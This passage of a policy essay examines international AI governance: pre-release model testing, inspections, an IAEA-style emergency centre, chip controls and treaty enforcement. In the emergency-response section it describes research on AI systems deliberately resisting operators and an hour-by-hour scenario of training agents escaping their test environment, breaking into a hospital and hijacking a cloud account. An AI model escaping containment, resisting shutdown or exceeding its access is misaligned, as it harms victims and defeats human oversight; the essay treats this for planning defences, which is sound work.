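On 11 October, *The Telegraph* reported that the Trump administration had dropped the request. The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models* described the change as a softer American stance on international AI safety. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed the next day that AISI would be able to test new models before release. When Bloomberg asked him how long this would last, he said a country that relies on others' technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI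 Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*).

A foreign tester needs consent from both the company and the company's home government, and either can withdraw it. Britain is one of the closest allies of the United States and still lost early access to several important models. An international agency with Chinese and Russian staff would probably find access much harder to get. A written agreement would help a little, as it does for OSART reviews, where both sides settle the scope, documents and confidentiality rules before anyone travels. For AI testing, the agreement could set how many days before a release the testers receive the model.

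AISI's own tests show what a model does, but even full access to the model would not show whether the developer's test environment leaks, whether the company keeps proper logs or who can copy the weights. Weaknesses in these areas were behind many of the summer's incidents, and finding them requires visiting the developer.

### What needs consent and what needs a treaty

*Verification methods for international AI agreements*, a 2024 paper by Wasil and colleagues, sorts ten ways of detecting unauthorised training or data centres into three groups. Some need little or no access to the suspected country, some need its approval, and some need rules about advanced hardware. The same approach works for the inspections that a limited agency might carry out:

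| Check | What it could establish | Who has to agree | Could it start now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and public sources | Where large data centres are | Nobody | Yes |
| Review of a national regulator | Whether its rules, staff and powers are adequate | The state | Yes, where there is a regulator |
| Review of a developer's test site | Whether containment and logs meet a standard | The developer and the state | Yes |
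| Testing a model before release | Some of what it can do | The developer and, in practice, its government | It already happens |
| Repeated checks of declared data centres | How many chips there are and roughly how much they ran | States, in a standing agreement | As a trial |
| Short-notice visits to undeclared sites | Whether a declaration is complete | States, in a treaty | No |

A government could in principle invite inspectors to any site for a day, even an undeclared one, but a government with something to hide will not invite them. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal verification system, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that states have notoriously violated it. The Soviet Union ran a huge secret biological weapons programme for years, and the outside world learned its full extent mainly from defectors.

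A treaty cannot force a country to admit inspectors either, as Iran and North Korea have shown. But it makes refusal a breach of an agreement, which other governments can respond to.

Nuclear practice also includes an option between invited reviews and compulsory checks. The five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the NPT have each offered some of their civilian facilities for safeguards, and the IAEA chooses a few of them to inspect. The United States and China could each make a similar offer of one data centre. The visits would show very little about either country's overall AI programme, since each would pick a site with nothing sensitive in it. But inspectors would learn how to count chips and check logs without seeing trade secrets, and both governments would find out how much inspection they can tolerate.

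States could agree to compulsory inspections without agreeing to limit AI development. They could promise to accept visits that check only whether developers follow a containment standard, and a developer that passed could then train whatever it liked. A limited agency could therefore make good use of a modest inspection treaty. It would have much less use for detailed compute accounting, which mainly shows that a training run was declared or stayed below a limit. So far, no states have promised each other to do either.

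## Emergency response

Reports, standards and inspections mostly matter before or after an accident, while emergency response takes place during one. In a nuclear accident, the IAEA passes on information, works out what may happen next, and arranges help for countries that want it. It does not take charge, and the people who shut down a damaged reactor work for the plant's operator.

### The IAEA's emergency centre

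The IAEA opened its Incident and Emergency Centre in Vienna in 2005. The centre deals with nuclear and radiological emergencies, whether caused by accident, negligence or a deliberate act (IAEA's *Incident and Emergency Centre*). In October 2024 it operated around the clock, with 29 permanent experts and over 200 other staff on standby for a major emergency (IAEA's *From Preparedness to Resilience*).

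An alert goes through roughly these steps:

1. An official at a contact point that the country has named in advance files a report on a secure website, the Unified System for Information Exchange in Incidents and Emergencies (USIE).
2. The manager on duty in Vienna checks with the contact point that the report is genuine and asks for any missing details.
3. The centre shares the report with other countries. More than 1,500 people in 173 countries and 21 international organisations use the website.
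4. Analysts assess the plant's condition and where radiation might spread. They use data from the country concerned, weather forecasts from the World Meteorological Organization, and readings from national monitoring stations.
5. The centre offers help. If the country accepts, the centre looks for experts and equipment that other states have registered in its Response and Assistance Network.
6. It also tells the public what it knows.

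On 1 January 2024 an earthquake struck Japan at 07:10 UTC. Just over an hour later, the centre's duty manager received a message through USIE that the earthquake might have affected six nuclear power plants. At midday Japan reported that all its plants were operating normally, and other countries received the report within seconds. The centre had no emergency to handle, but it saved dozens of governments from having to call Tokyo.

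Countries reported 35 events through USIE between July 2024 and June 2025, or about three a month, according to the IAEA's *Nuclear and Radiation Safety* (2025). That leaves the staff plenty of time to practise, and the centre ran 13 international exercises that year in a series called ConvEx. The largest type, ConvEx-3, takes place every three to five years, and 83 countries took part in 2017, according to an IAEA brochure.

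In June 2025, Romania hosted the latest ConvEx-3, a 36-hour simulation of a severe accident at the Cernavodă power plant. Romania made a mock request for assistance, and field teams from eight countries, including the United States, France and Israel, practised measuring radiation there with the agency. The agency and the countries that sent teams were still revising the assistance network's manual in light of recent requests for equipment.

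### Help on request

The Assistance Convention, which states adopted on the same day in 1986 as the treaty on early notification, had 122 parties by 2020, according to the IAEA. Under Article 2, a country can ask any other party or the IAEA for help, even if the accident happened elsewhere. It must say what kind of help it needs, and the countries it asks must answer promptly, but they may refuse or set conditions, including payment.

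Under Article 3, the country that asked for assistance has overall control of it within its own territory. A foreign team can run its own equipment, but it cannot order an evacuation or take over a plant. The agency cannot send a team to a country that does not want one.

The mission to the United Arab Emirates in October 2026 involved even less intervention. The operator of the Barakah plant dealt with the incident of 17 May under the national nuclear regulator's supervision. The government then requested an advisory mission, which finished on 20 October, five months after the incident. Khaleej Times reports that the experts reviewed the plant's performance, the operator's actions, the emergency arrangements and the communication with the regulator. They found that the operator had managed the incident effectively and kept it from getting worse.

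The mission could only help with future emergencies, since this one was long over. The account comes from the UAE's state news agency, and a host government is more likely to publicise praise than criticism. Even so, an AI agency could offer the same service fairly easily. After a control incident, a developer could invite experts to review when its staff noticed the problem, how quickly they stopped the agents and whom they told.

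### Who could stop an AI system

A nuclear plant has one operator, one regulator and a fixed location. In an AI emergency, the developer, the computers its agents are using and the victims may all be in different countries, each controlling only part of the problem.

| Task | Who can do it | What an agency could add |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the event | The developer, the victim, a cloud company or an outside researcher | Compare reports from several countries |
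| Isolate servers | Their owner or the cloud company; national authorities may be able to order it | Find the right person to call |
| Revoke passwords and access keys | Whoever issued them | Pass on a list of stolen ones |
| Withdraw a model | The developer, if it controls access; its home government, if the law allows | Advise on whether the danger justifies it |
| Warn victims | The developer or a national cyber-emergency team | Reach countries where neither has a contact |

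Most of these powers initially rest with private companies. A company can cut off its own agents in minutes without asking a government, whereas a government usually needs a legal basis and often needs the company to tell it what is happening. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, observe that private companies hold most of the information about how AI systems behave and fail. The IAEA receives radiation readings from 54 countries, but there are no comparable readings for an AI agency to monitor.

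National cyber-emergency teams already warn one another about attacks, so a new agency would need to offer something more. Those teams know how to find an intruder and clean a server, but they are less likely to know how to recognise a particular developer's AI agents from the traces they leave, or what evidence the developer should save before shutting the agents down. AI security institutes have more of that knowledge, though few of them have an emergency role.

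The clearest recent demonstration of who can stop a model came on 12 June 2026. At 5:21 p.m. Washington time, Anthropic received a US government order to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two of its most advanced models, for every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers that day. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the order did not itself require a general shutdown. The company chose one to be sure of complying. The shutdown lasted 18 days.

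The government relied on export controls. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig calls this an escalation in their use on frontier models. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. It said the technique had revealed only minor software flaws, which other public models could also find, and that the case did not justify recalling a product with hundreds of millions of users.

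Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion. A neutral team of experts might have settled the technical question sooner, if the US government had been willing to show its evidence. But an agency without powers could not have imposed or ended the shutdown. Other governments, such as Britain's or India's, could have blocked Fable 5 at home, but they could not have kept it running for their citizens once the United States and Anthropic had cut them off.

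### Preparing for loss of control

In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a report for the research institute RAND, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no clear threshold for when losing control of an AI system should trigger an emergency response. Detection depends mostly on the developers' own tests and monitoring. Staff at an AI agency would therefore not know when to start an emergency response.

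Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, propose eight criteria for deciding whether an event needs international coordination, merits an alert, or is something other countries can ignore. Some events, such as a developer losing control of a model or someone copying its weights out, go straight to the first group even if nobody has confirmed any harm. This approach is based on the World Health Organization's rule that countries must report even a single case of smallpox.

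The researchers applied their criteria to ten incidents. They judged that five needed international coordination, two needed an alert and three needed no international response. The criteria worked best for sudden, serious events with an identifiable cause. They also let an agency group small incidents that share a cause, which matters when AI agents do a little damage in many places. But the researchers both wrote the criteria and judged the cases, so a trial with duty officers would be a better test.

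Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, separates accidents, in which interacting systems run out of control, from cases in which an AI system deliberately resists its operators. For accidents he recommends "circuit breakers", automatic cut-offs like those that halt a stock market in a crash. They could operate within one facility, across a country, or worldwide. For a system that resists, he proposes increasingly severe steps, from isolating the system to shutting down networks and, at the extreme, electricity. Officials would keep each step in place until they had checked that the danger was over.

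Gruetzemacher says that circuit breakers would be relatively easy politically to introduce now. That is plausible for one company's test environment, but his worldwide version would need agreements for several countries to shut systems down simultaneously. He also accepts that the most drastic measures should generally not be triggered automatically, because a false alarm could do enormous damage.

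*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, by Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), is the most systematic attempt to work out what governments need. It lists 65 things a government might have to do in an AI crisis and assesses some of them against a range of scenarios. Coordination within a government and with other countries was useful in the widest range of scenarios. But the researchers judged that mobilising institutions would change the outcome in 4 per cent of scenarios, and cutting off a deployed model in 32 per cent, more than any other action they assessed.

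That contrast counts against an agency that can only coordinate. The numbers are very tentative, however, because the researchers rated only 13 of the 65 actions and gave each at most two ratings. They also judged that a competent government could improvise only one of the 13 in time, and this finding about preparation is probably more reliable. They recommend that each government take two inexpensive steps: choose a lead institution for every type of crisis, and check that its contacts with AI companies and allies work.

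Some governments have started planning for AI emergencies. China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). In the United States, RAND runs exercises in which participants play the president's top security officials and recommend a response to an AI crisis. These exercises test decisions within one government, so they would not reveal problems in contacting another, such as an outdated phone number for its duty officer.

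### A scenario, hour by hour

Suppose a company in country A is training a group of agents, and the agents break into systems in countries B, C and D. The agency has a list of contacts who answer at any hour and a few experts on call. The last column shows where it would need authority that a limited agency lacks.

| Hour | What happens | What the agency can do with contacts and expertise | What would take an order |
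|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | On a Saturday morning, agents get out of their test environment in A. They enter a university's computing cluster in B with a leaked password. | Nothing, because nobody has noticed | None yet |
| 3 | From B they break into a hospital's booking system in C. They also take over a customer's account at a cloud company in D and use it to run an openly released model. | Still nothing | None yet |
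| 7 | The booking system fails. C's cyber-emergency team traces the intruder to B, suspects criminals and calls the agency. | Confirm the report with C's official contact and call B's | None yet |
| 10 | The university finds notes that the agents left for one another. | Recognise the notes as the work of AI agents; ask contacts in countries with frontier developers to have the companies check their logs | Disconnecting the cluster, if the university refuses |
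| 13 | The company in A finds the agents and stops them. It wants to continue similar training runs. | Tell A what the victims have found and recommend a wider pause | Stopping the other runs and preserving the logs |
| 15 | The logs point to the account in D. The cloud company will not suspend a paying customer without an order. | Reach D's contact and explain the urgency | Suspending the account |
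| 24 | C asks for help in restoring the booking system. | Find experts in other countries who can work remotely | Obtaining the company's logs, if it will not share them |
| 72 | The hospital takes bookings again. | Send other developers a warning about the fault in the test environment | Making them fix the same fault |

The agency contributes most at hour 10. Without it, the university might spend days working out which company to ask, and a message to the wrong address could go unread. C's contact might also treat a failed booking system as a local crime, while the agency could see that reports from two countries had the same cause. Gomez and colleagues' first criterion is whether AI was a factor, which nobody in C could have known at hour 7. The criterion allows for different levels of confidence, and a duty officer should be free to open a case on suspicion.

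Every order in the last column falls under some country's law. A's government might be able to stop the training runs, for example, and a court in D could probably have the account suspended. Giving the agency those powers would save time, but governments would have good reason to hesitate. At hour 10 the agency might blame the wrong developer, and an order based on that error could cut off a service that millions of people were using.

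They could instead agree beforehand on what each will do when another asks for help. The Council of Europe's 2001 cybercrime convention already requires each party to keep a contact point available at all hours, and lets one party ask another to preserve computer data quickly. A similar agreement for AI could commit D's authorities to order, under D's own law, a 24-hour suspension of suspicious accounts when the agency relays a request. Neither China nor Russia has joined the 2001 convention, so the governments most willing to sign an AI agreement might not be the ones whose help is most urgently needed.

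Wilkinson and colleagues, in work published by the London institute Chatham House, recommend drafting such agreements before a crisis creates the political will to adopt them. As a precedent, they cite a plan to phase down a group of gases used in refrigeration, which was drafted years before governments adopted it in 2016. They would also form rapid-response teams within the network of AI security institutes, starting among allies that already share intelligence. That is probably the quickest way to get skilled people. But the contact list should include many more countries than those that supply the teams, since the agents or their victims could be outside the alliance.

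Governments could rehearse the scenario now, before settling who belongs to an agency. In a first exercise, they might only call every contact on a weekend and see who answers. In a later one, they could give each country part of the evidence and measure how long the countries take to identify the developer. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) grades countries on their AI governance, and one of its criteria is whether a country has held an emergency exercise with an AI scenario since 2024.

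### Speed, open weights and attacks by states

In the scenario, the agents had reached all three victims four hours before anyone called the agency, so a quicker duty officer would not have prevented that. Gruetzemacher warns that some losses of control could happen faster than people can make decisions, and for those only automatic measures would be quick enough. For instance, a test environment could stop all its agents whenever one contacted an unknown outside address. He adds that a circuit breaker should disconnect the system if the breaker itself fails.

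A false alarm in a test environment wastes a few hours of work. Mistakenly shutting down a model with hundreds of millions of users could be far more disruptive, as the 18 days without Fable 5 suggest. Developers can therefore make the cut-offs in their test environments very sensitive, but would need more evidence before withdrawing a public service. An agency could help write the standard for test cut-offs, and its experts could advise on withdrawing public services. It would be useful mainly for work that takes hours or days, such as finding other victims.

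Emergencies are harder to handle when a model's weights have been openly released. The US order took effect within hours because Anthropic could switch off access to its models. Nobody can switch off a model that people have downloaded. At hour 15, suspending the account in D would stop one copy of the open model, but the agents could start another wherever they had access to enough computing power. Somani and colleagues add that users can modify open models with little oversight, which makes problems harder to detect.

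Even an agency with strong powers could do little about copies of a model on private machines. It could order cloud companies to remove the model, but otherwise it would have to do what a limited agency does, which is to describe how the model attacks, warn likely targets and help them fix the weaknesses it uses. A limited agency's lack of authority therefore matters less in this case than when only the developer can run the model.

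When a state carries out the attack, the contact list may be useless, because the country that knows most has no reason to answer. The IAEA had to work in such conditions during the attacks on Iran in March 2026. Its emergency centre collected information and put a regional network of radiation monitors on alert, although the conflict limited communications, as the IAEA (2026) told its Board. In June its experts were on standby to travel to the region if an accident happened. The agency could condemn attacks on nuclear sites but could not stop them.

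An AI agency could similarly help a hospital recover without first deciding who had attacked it. This makes sense because the hospital needs its booking system back, and an accusation needs strong evidence. But victims might be reluctant to show their networks to an agency whose staff included citizens of the country suspected of the attack. They would probably turn to allies first, while rival governments would probably use a direct line like the US-China incident channel. The agency would still be useful to countries with few allies and no large cyber-emergency team, as long as they could choose which experts to let in.

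## Controls that need agreement among the leading AI states

A limited agency that learned of a dangerous training run could warn other governments and recommend a delay, but it could not order one. That would require frontier controls, most of which governments would hesitate to accept unless their rivals did too.

### What each control costs

| Control | What a state gives up | Why it would hesitate if a rival refused |
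|---|---|---|
| Cap on training compute | Its developers' largest future models | The rival could overtake it |
| Licences for frontier projects | The final say on when a project starts | The rival could start while its own developers waited |
| Power to block a release | Income from the model and its citizens' use of it | Customers would go to the rival's products |
| Tracking of advanced chips | Secrecy about its computing sites, including military ones | Only its own sites would be exposed |
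| Bans on certain research | Part of its science and of the industry built on it | The rival could hire the researchers |
| Sanctions on violators | Trade with the violator | The rival could take over that trade |

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. Even an equal cap on training would affect the two countries differently, because the leader could keep using its existing models while the country behind would lose the chance to catch up by training bigger ones.

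Governments could first introduce licences and release controls nationally. Belfield compares national approval of training runs to the permits that regulators already issue for rocket launches and some high-risk biology experiments. After training, the regulator could delay a model's release until the developer had run more tests or added safeguards. A government risks little by giving these powers to its own regulator, because it can change the law if the country falls behind. It risks much more by giving them to an international body, whose foreign officials could learn its developers' plans and delay them. Release controls also wouldn't stop a company from continuing to use a blocked model internally.

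Tracking AI chips doesn't limit anyone's AI by itself, but states would need it to verify that others are complying with a cap. The tracking records would also serve as a list of targets. Scher and colleagues consider it an advantage that chips concentrated in known locations are easier to monitor and, in a crisis, to attack. A government that fears war with its rival will probably see this as a reason to hide its chips.

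The case for banning research on better algorithms is that a cap on compute weakens as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. But a few people with ordinary computers can do this research, so a state would find it much harder to check that a rival had stopped it than to check that a rival had closed a data centre.

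### The MIRI draft agreement

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that considers superintelligence, meaning AI smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, a threat to human survival. Their draft treaty would stop anyone from building it until researchers knew how to do so safely, which they think could take decades. It sets three levels for new training runs:

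- Above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, training is forbidden.
- Between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>, the developer must submit its code and data and use only methods on an approved list. It can start only when American and Chinese inspectors at the site have both agreed in writing.
- Below 10<sup>22</sup>, no approval is necessary.

People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train them further with more than 10<sup>23</sup> operations. The treaty's technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

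These limits are very strict. The ban begins at a hundredth of the compute threshold in California's reporting law. It would have ruled out DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024 that was trained with about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. Scher and colleagues point out that states have accepted limits below what they already had. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, for example, the main naval powers scrapped dozens of large warships.

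Within 120 days, every group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility under continuous monitoring. Monitors would also follow new chips from the factory to the data centre. Sixteen H100s would need about a week to reach the lower threshold of 10<sup>22</sup> operations and two years to reach the upper threshold of 10<sup>24</sup>, so a small group with hidden chips could cross the lower one but would struggle to reach the upper one.

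The research rules cover more efficient training methods, training spread over many small sites, alternatives to machine learning, and better AI chips. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the leading AI companies have only around 5,000 technical staff. They also estimate that millions of people have basic AI skills, one of whom might discover a more efficient method.

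An Executive Council would run the treaty, initially with the United States and China as its only members. Both would have to agree to any new measure, and either could veto the technical body's decisions. Challenge inspections, which are visits to suspected sites at 24 hours' notice, would need the council's consensus. This is a problem because each country could block an inspection of its own territory. It could likewise block a formal finding that it had broken the treaty.

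The draft partly makes up for this by letting both countries run their own intelligence operations and see everything the technical body learns. It also allows any party to take "Protective Actions" as a last resort, including cyberattacks, seizure of chips and military strikes. The other parties promise not to retaliate if the action is measured. That promise would be hard to rely on after an American strike on a Chinese data centre or a Chinese strike on an American one.

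To leave the treaty, a state would have to give a year's notice and then hand over or disable its large chip clusters. It would still face force if it went on to develop superintelligence.

The design assumes that American and Chinese leaders come to see superintelligence as a threat to their own countries' survival. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that neither government was worried enough in mid-2025. They suggest starting with a joint declaration that includes a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The two governments would then exchange confidential reports on their most consequential systems and notify each other of large training runs. After that, they would negotiate limits and test ways of checking chips.

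They also warn that delay would make compliance with the treaty harder to check. The draft mainly tries to prevent new training, on the assumption that the models of August 2025 could not do much dangerous AI research themselves. Once models can do such research, inspectors would also have to check what people use them for, which is harder.

### The Secure Chips Agreement

Belfield's agreement needs far fewer governments to join at the start. The United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea control the most important steps in making advanced AI chips. They would export large quantities of these chips only to countries whose AI rules the international agency had certified. A country that failed certification could regain access by improving its rules.

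He would build this up from existing export controls in four phases:

1. Each chip gets a unique identity, and suppliers record every transfer in a registry.
2. Auditors make random checks. If a chip goes missing, the last recorded holder is responsible.
3. Manufacturers build controls into the chips.
4. The supplier states withhold chips from countries without certified rules.

One built-in control would check a chip's location by timing its reply to a signal. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within five milliseconds cannot be more than 750 km away. Another would slow or disable the chip unless it regularly received a new permit. A third would prevent a frontier training run from starting until several parties had approved it, which would amount to a licence enforced by the hardware.

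Losing access to new chips would hurt because chips improve so quickly that a stockpile soon becomes outdated. The effect on ordinary electronics would be small, since Belfield estimates that these chips make up less than 1 per cent of even high-end chips.

The agreement depends on the supplier states having a common interest in preventing "compute havens", countries that attract developers with lax rules, and on the United States keeping its export controls. China would not need to sign it. Belfield accepts that the agreement could increase tension with China, but adds that it would at least offer China a way to regain access, which the controls in force in 2024 did not. Large importers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates might resent rules made by the countries that already have the chips. Excluded states would also have more reason to smuggle chips, make their own or develop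 algorithms that need fewer of them.

A more serious weakness is that the agreement has the least power over the United States, which has the most advanced developers. The other suppliers could in theory stop deliveries to it, but they depend on it for technology and, in several cases, for defence. The United States also has no federal regulator of the kind the agency would certify. The agreement could prevent a new competitor from training frontier models under weak rules, but it would do little to make the United States accept strict rules.

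### The deterrence condition

A government that is thinking of breaking a rule can compare what it would gain with what it risks losing. In the simplest model, breaking the rule is unattractive when

**probability of detection × loss if caught > gain**

The loss is how much worse off the violator would be than if it had obeyed. Detection by itself may cost it nothing, so the calculation should also include the chance that a penalty follows. Suppose a secret training run is worth 10 to a government, in any unit:

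| Situation | Chance of detection | Chance that a penalty follows | Size of the penalty | Expected loss | Does cheating pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak inspection | 20% | 100% | 40 | 8 | Yes |
| Better inspection | 50% | 100% | 40 | 20 | No |
| Excellent inspection, small penalty | 95% | 100% | 8 | 7.6 | Yes |
| Excellent inspection, probable veto | 95% | 20% | 40 | 7.6 | Yes |

If a violator stands to gain 10 and is sure to face a penalty of 40 if caught, any chance of detection above 25 per cent deters it. If the penalty is only 8, even certain detection isn't enough. A probable veto has the same effect because it reduces a penalty of 40 to an average of 8, and better inspection can't solve either problem.

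The numbers are invented, and governments rarely calculate this precisely. The gain is especially uncertain in AI. A government might believe the first superintelligence would bring lasting dominance and value it at 1,000. A penalty of 40 would then hardly matter.

It would help if other states could stop the project before it succeeded, because the violator would then lose the gain as well. Cheating would be unattractive when

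**probability of detection × loss if caught > probability of escaping detection × gain**

A detection rate of 56 per cent would now be enough to deter cheating if the penalty were 8 and the gain 10, but it would have to exceed 96 per cent if the penalty were 40 and the gain 1,000. This helps to explain why the MIRI draft sets such tight limits on chips and allows the use of force.

But detection has to come early enough for others to act. Brundage notes that the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran aimed to keep the country about a year away from a weapon. He thinks the corresponding time for some dangerous steps in AI could be hours or even seconds, though it might also be months. A government that expects superintelligence to kill its own citizens needs little deterrence, though, because it sees no gain in building it.

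### Iran and North Korea

For a while, the great powers agreed to penalise Iran for nuclear violations. In 2002 an exiled opposition group revealed that Iran had a secret nuclear programme. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes how the IAEA then inspected, found violations and reported Iran to the UN Security Council. The Council imposed sanctions. After negotiations, Iran accepted limits and extensive inspections under a 2015 deal in return for sanctions relief.

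The United States left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018 and reimposed its own sanctions, although IAEA reports still confirmed that Iran was complying. Iran faced much of the penalty whether it complied or not, so it had less to lose by breaking the deal's limits. As American pressure grew, Iran broke them step by step while inspectors were still in the country. The same problem could weaken a chip agreement. A country that already cannot buy the best chips has little to fear from a threat to withhold them, though it might respond to an offer to restore supply.

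The 2015 deal also let any remaining party bring back the UN's sanctions, and no permanent member of the Security Council could veto this. Britain, France and Germany did this in 2025. Russia and China called the move invalid, so the sanctions' effect still depended partly on whether those two countries would apply them.

By then Israel and the United States had bombed Iran's nuclear sites. According to Libnanews' *Iran* (2026), Iran had declared an enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, and inspectors were due there the next day, but the attacks prevented the visit. More strikes followed in the war that began in February 2026.

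La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026) reports that on 15 November Iranian deputy foreign minister Kazem Gharibabadi ruled out IAEA access to the damaged nuclear sites until the war was definitively over and Iran's conditions were met. Inspectors have visited the Bushehr power plant, but the IAEA does not know what has happened to 440.9 kg of highly enriched uranium. It thinks this could be enough for up to ten weapons if Iran enriched it further. Libnanews rightly cautions that the figure is an estimate for June 2025, and that failing to verify the stock does not prove Iran has diverted it.

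The IAEA has asked Iran for "incremental steps" towards inspections (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*). At a Board meeting on 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, 2026). Iran's ambassador replied that blaming his country reversed cause and effect, according to the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV (*Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*, 2026). He is right that the attacks interrupted the inspections, but Iran has since chosen to keep inspectors out of the bombed sites.

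Bombing is one of the most severe penalties possible, but in Iran it ended much of the monitoring that could have shown whether it had worked. A strike on a data centre might also end monitoring, and a copy of the model could survive elsewhere.

North Korea is a simpler case of a government that valued the weapon more than it feared the penalty. It left the NPT in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The Security Council then imposed sanctions under Resolution 1718. Scher and colleagues cite the sanctions as a precedent for penalising a state that has left a treaty, but concede that the sanctions did not stop North Korea's nuclear programme. In 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that monitored compliance with them. In October 2026 the IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, told the UN that the programme was still growing without any IAEA oversight, according to an Associated Press report carried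 by Boston 25 News.

### Syria and Russia

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks compliance with the treaty that bans these weapons. Syria joined the treaty in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus and an American threat of force. The OPCW then oversaw the destruction of about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals, on terms that Russia and the United States had agreed.

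Investigators later concluded that Syrian government forces had continued to use chemical weapons. In 2017 Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN-backed team that had been identifying those responsible. The OPCW's members responded by voting to let the organisation identify them itself. This avoided Russia's veto over fact-finding, but Russia could still veto penalties in the Security Council. The OPCW suspended some of Syria's membership rights in 2021, but Wasil notes that Russia's support for Syria in the Security Council blocked tougher measures.

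Russia could also protect itself. Washington concluded in 2024 that Russia had attacked Ukrainian soldiers with chemical weapons, and imposed sanctions. That November, Wasil wrote that the OPCW had not officially investigated the alleged violations. The treaty lets members demand a challenge inspection at 12 hours' notice, but no state is known to have demanded one. A similar power in an AI treaty might also go unused.

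Inspections can also end because of an unrelated dispute. New START, a treaty between the United States and Russia, limited their long-range nuclear weapons and let each inspect the other's. According to Wasil and colleagues, Russia halted inspections in August 2022 and suspended its participation six months later, citing Western support for Ukraine. Both countries said they would keep to the limits, but they had lost one of the main ways to verify this. A crisis over Taiwan could similarly end inspections under an AI treaty between the United States and China.

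Both of those countries have a veto in the Security Council, so the Council cannot enforce AI rules against either of them without its consent. The two designs offer two alternatives, action by individual states and the denial of chips. Either might work against a small country, but threats against a nuclear power would be dangerous and much less believable.

### What imperfect checks still achieve

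Wasil responds to this record by arguing that agreements can be useful even if they don't last forever or catch every violator. Inspectors give governments facts they can trust more than a rival's claims. Periods of good compliance also give researchers time to learn how to control advanced AI. He suggests that an agreement might provide 10, 30 or 50 years, depending on relations between the great powers.

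The nuclear deal with Iran partly supports him. Brundage thinks the current crisis might not have happened if the deal had survived. The IAEA had no access to the bombed sites, but Grossi could still tell the Security Council on 28 October that it had seen no attempt to repair or rebuild them since June 2025. His statement does not account for the missing uranium, but it gives other governments less reason to assume that Iran is rebuilding the sites.

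Inspectors sometimes establish the facts too late. The IAEA spent nearly two decades trying to clarify Syria's past nuclear work, and made significant progress only after Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024. In September 2026, Grossi reported that Assad's government had been building a reactor at the site Israel bombed in 2007, and that the reactor could have produced material for weapons.

An attacker can also learn from inspections how well its weapons worked. Gharibabadi said this was probably the purpose of the IAEA's request for access. He offered no evidence in the reported remarks, but a state that expects another attack has an obvious reason to worry about what inspections would reveal.

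How much this reply helps in AI depends on the purpose of the control. A rule that delays the spread of models that help people make biological weapons gives governments time to prepare vaccines and tighten checks on DNA orders, even if some developers eventually break it. The reply helps less with a ban on superintelligence if MIRI is right about the danger. Scher and colleagues credit the NPT with limiting the number of nuclear states, but argue that a single violation of the treaty they propose could be catastrophic.

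### Whether agreement has to come before a treaty

The MIRI draft depends on leaders changing their minds first, since neither country would otherwise accept such limits. Belfield expects some of the agreement to come later. Once suppliers provided chips only to countries with good regulation, other countries would have a reason to join even if they had disliked the idea at first.

Nuclear history offers some support for both views. France and China joined the NPT only in 1992, 24 years after it opened for signature, when most of the world had already accepted it. Limits on nuclear tests grew in stages. The 1963 treaty left out underground tests, which were hard to detect. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit those tests to 150 kilotons, and in 1996 states adopted a complete ban, though it has never entered into force.

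The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 made further agreements easier, but the United States and the Soviet Union already wanted a first agreement before they signed it. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened both of them the year before, and neither had to give up its arsenal.

The two governments did not have to agree on much else, and the same could be true of AI. One government might accept a cap because it fears losing control of its models, and the other because it expects to lose the race. Each would still have to prefer limits on both sides to limits on neither, and believe it could detect cheating in time to respond.

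Countries that import their chips could join a treaty before they fully agree with it, because their suppliers can reward them for joining. The United States and China would have to want the first limit before they signed, since no outside power can force it on them. Data exchanges and inspections might then give them enough confidence to accept a second limit.

The leading AI states may have less time to build that confidence than the nuclear powers had. Belfield notes that the IAEA agreed on its model for comprehensive inspections about thirteen years after its founding. If the estimate that Scher and colleagues cite holds, a cap on training compute would have to fall by two-thirds every year to stay equally strict, whereas uranium did not become three times easier to enrich each year during the IAEA's first thirteen years.

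## How far governments agree today

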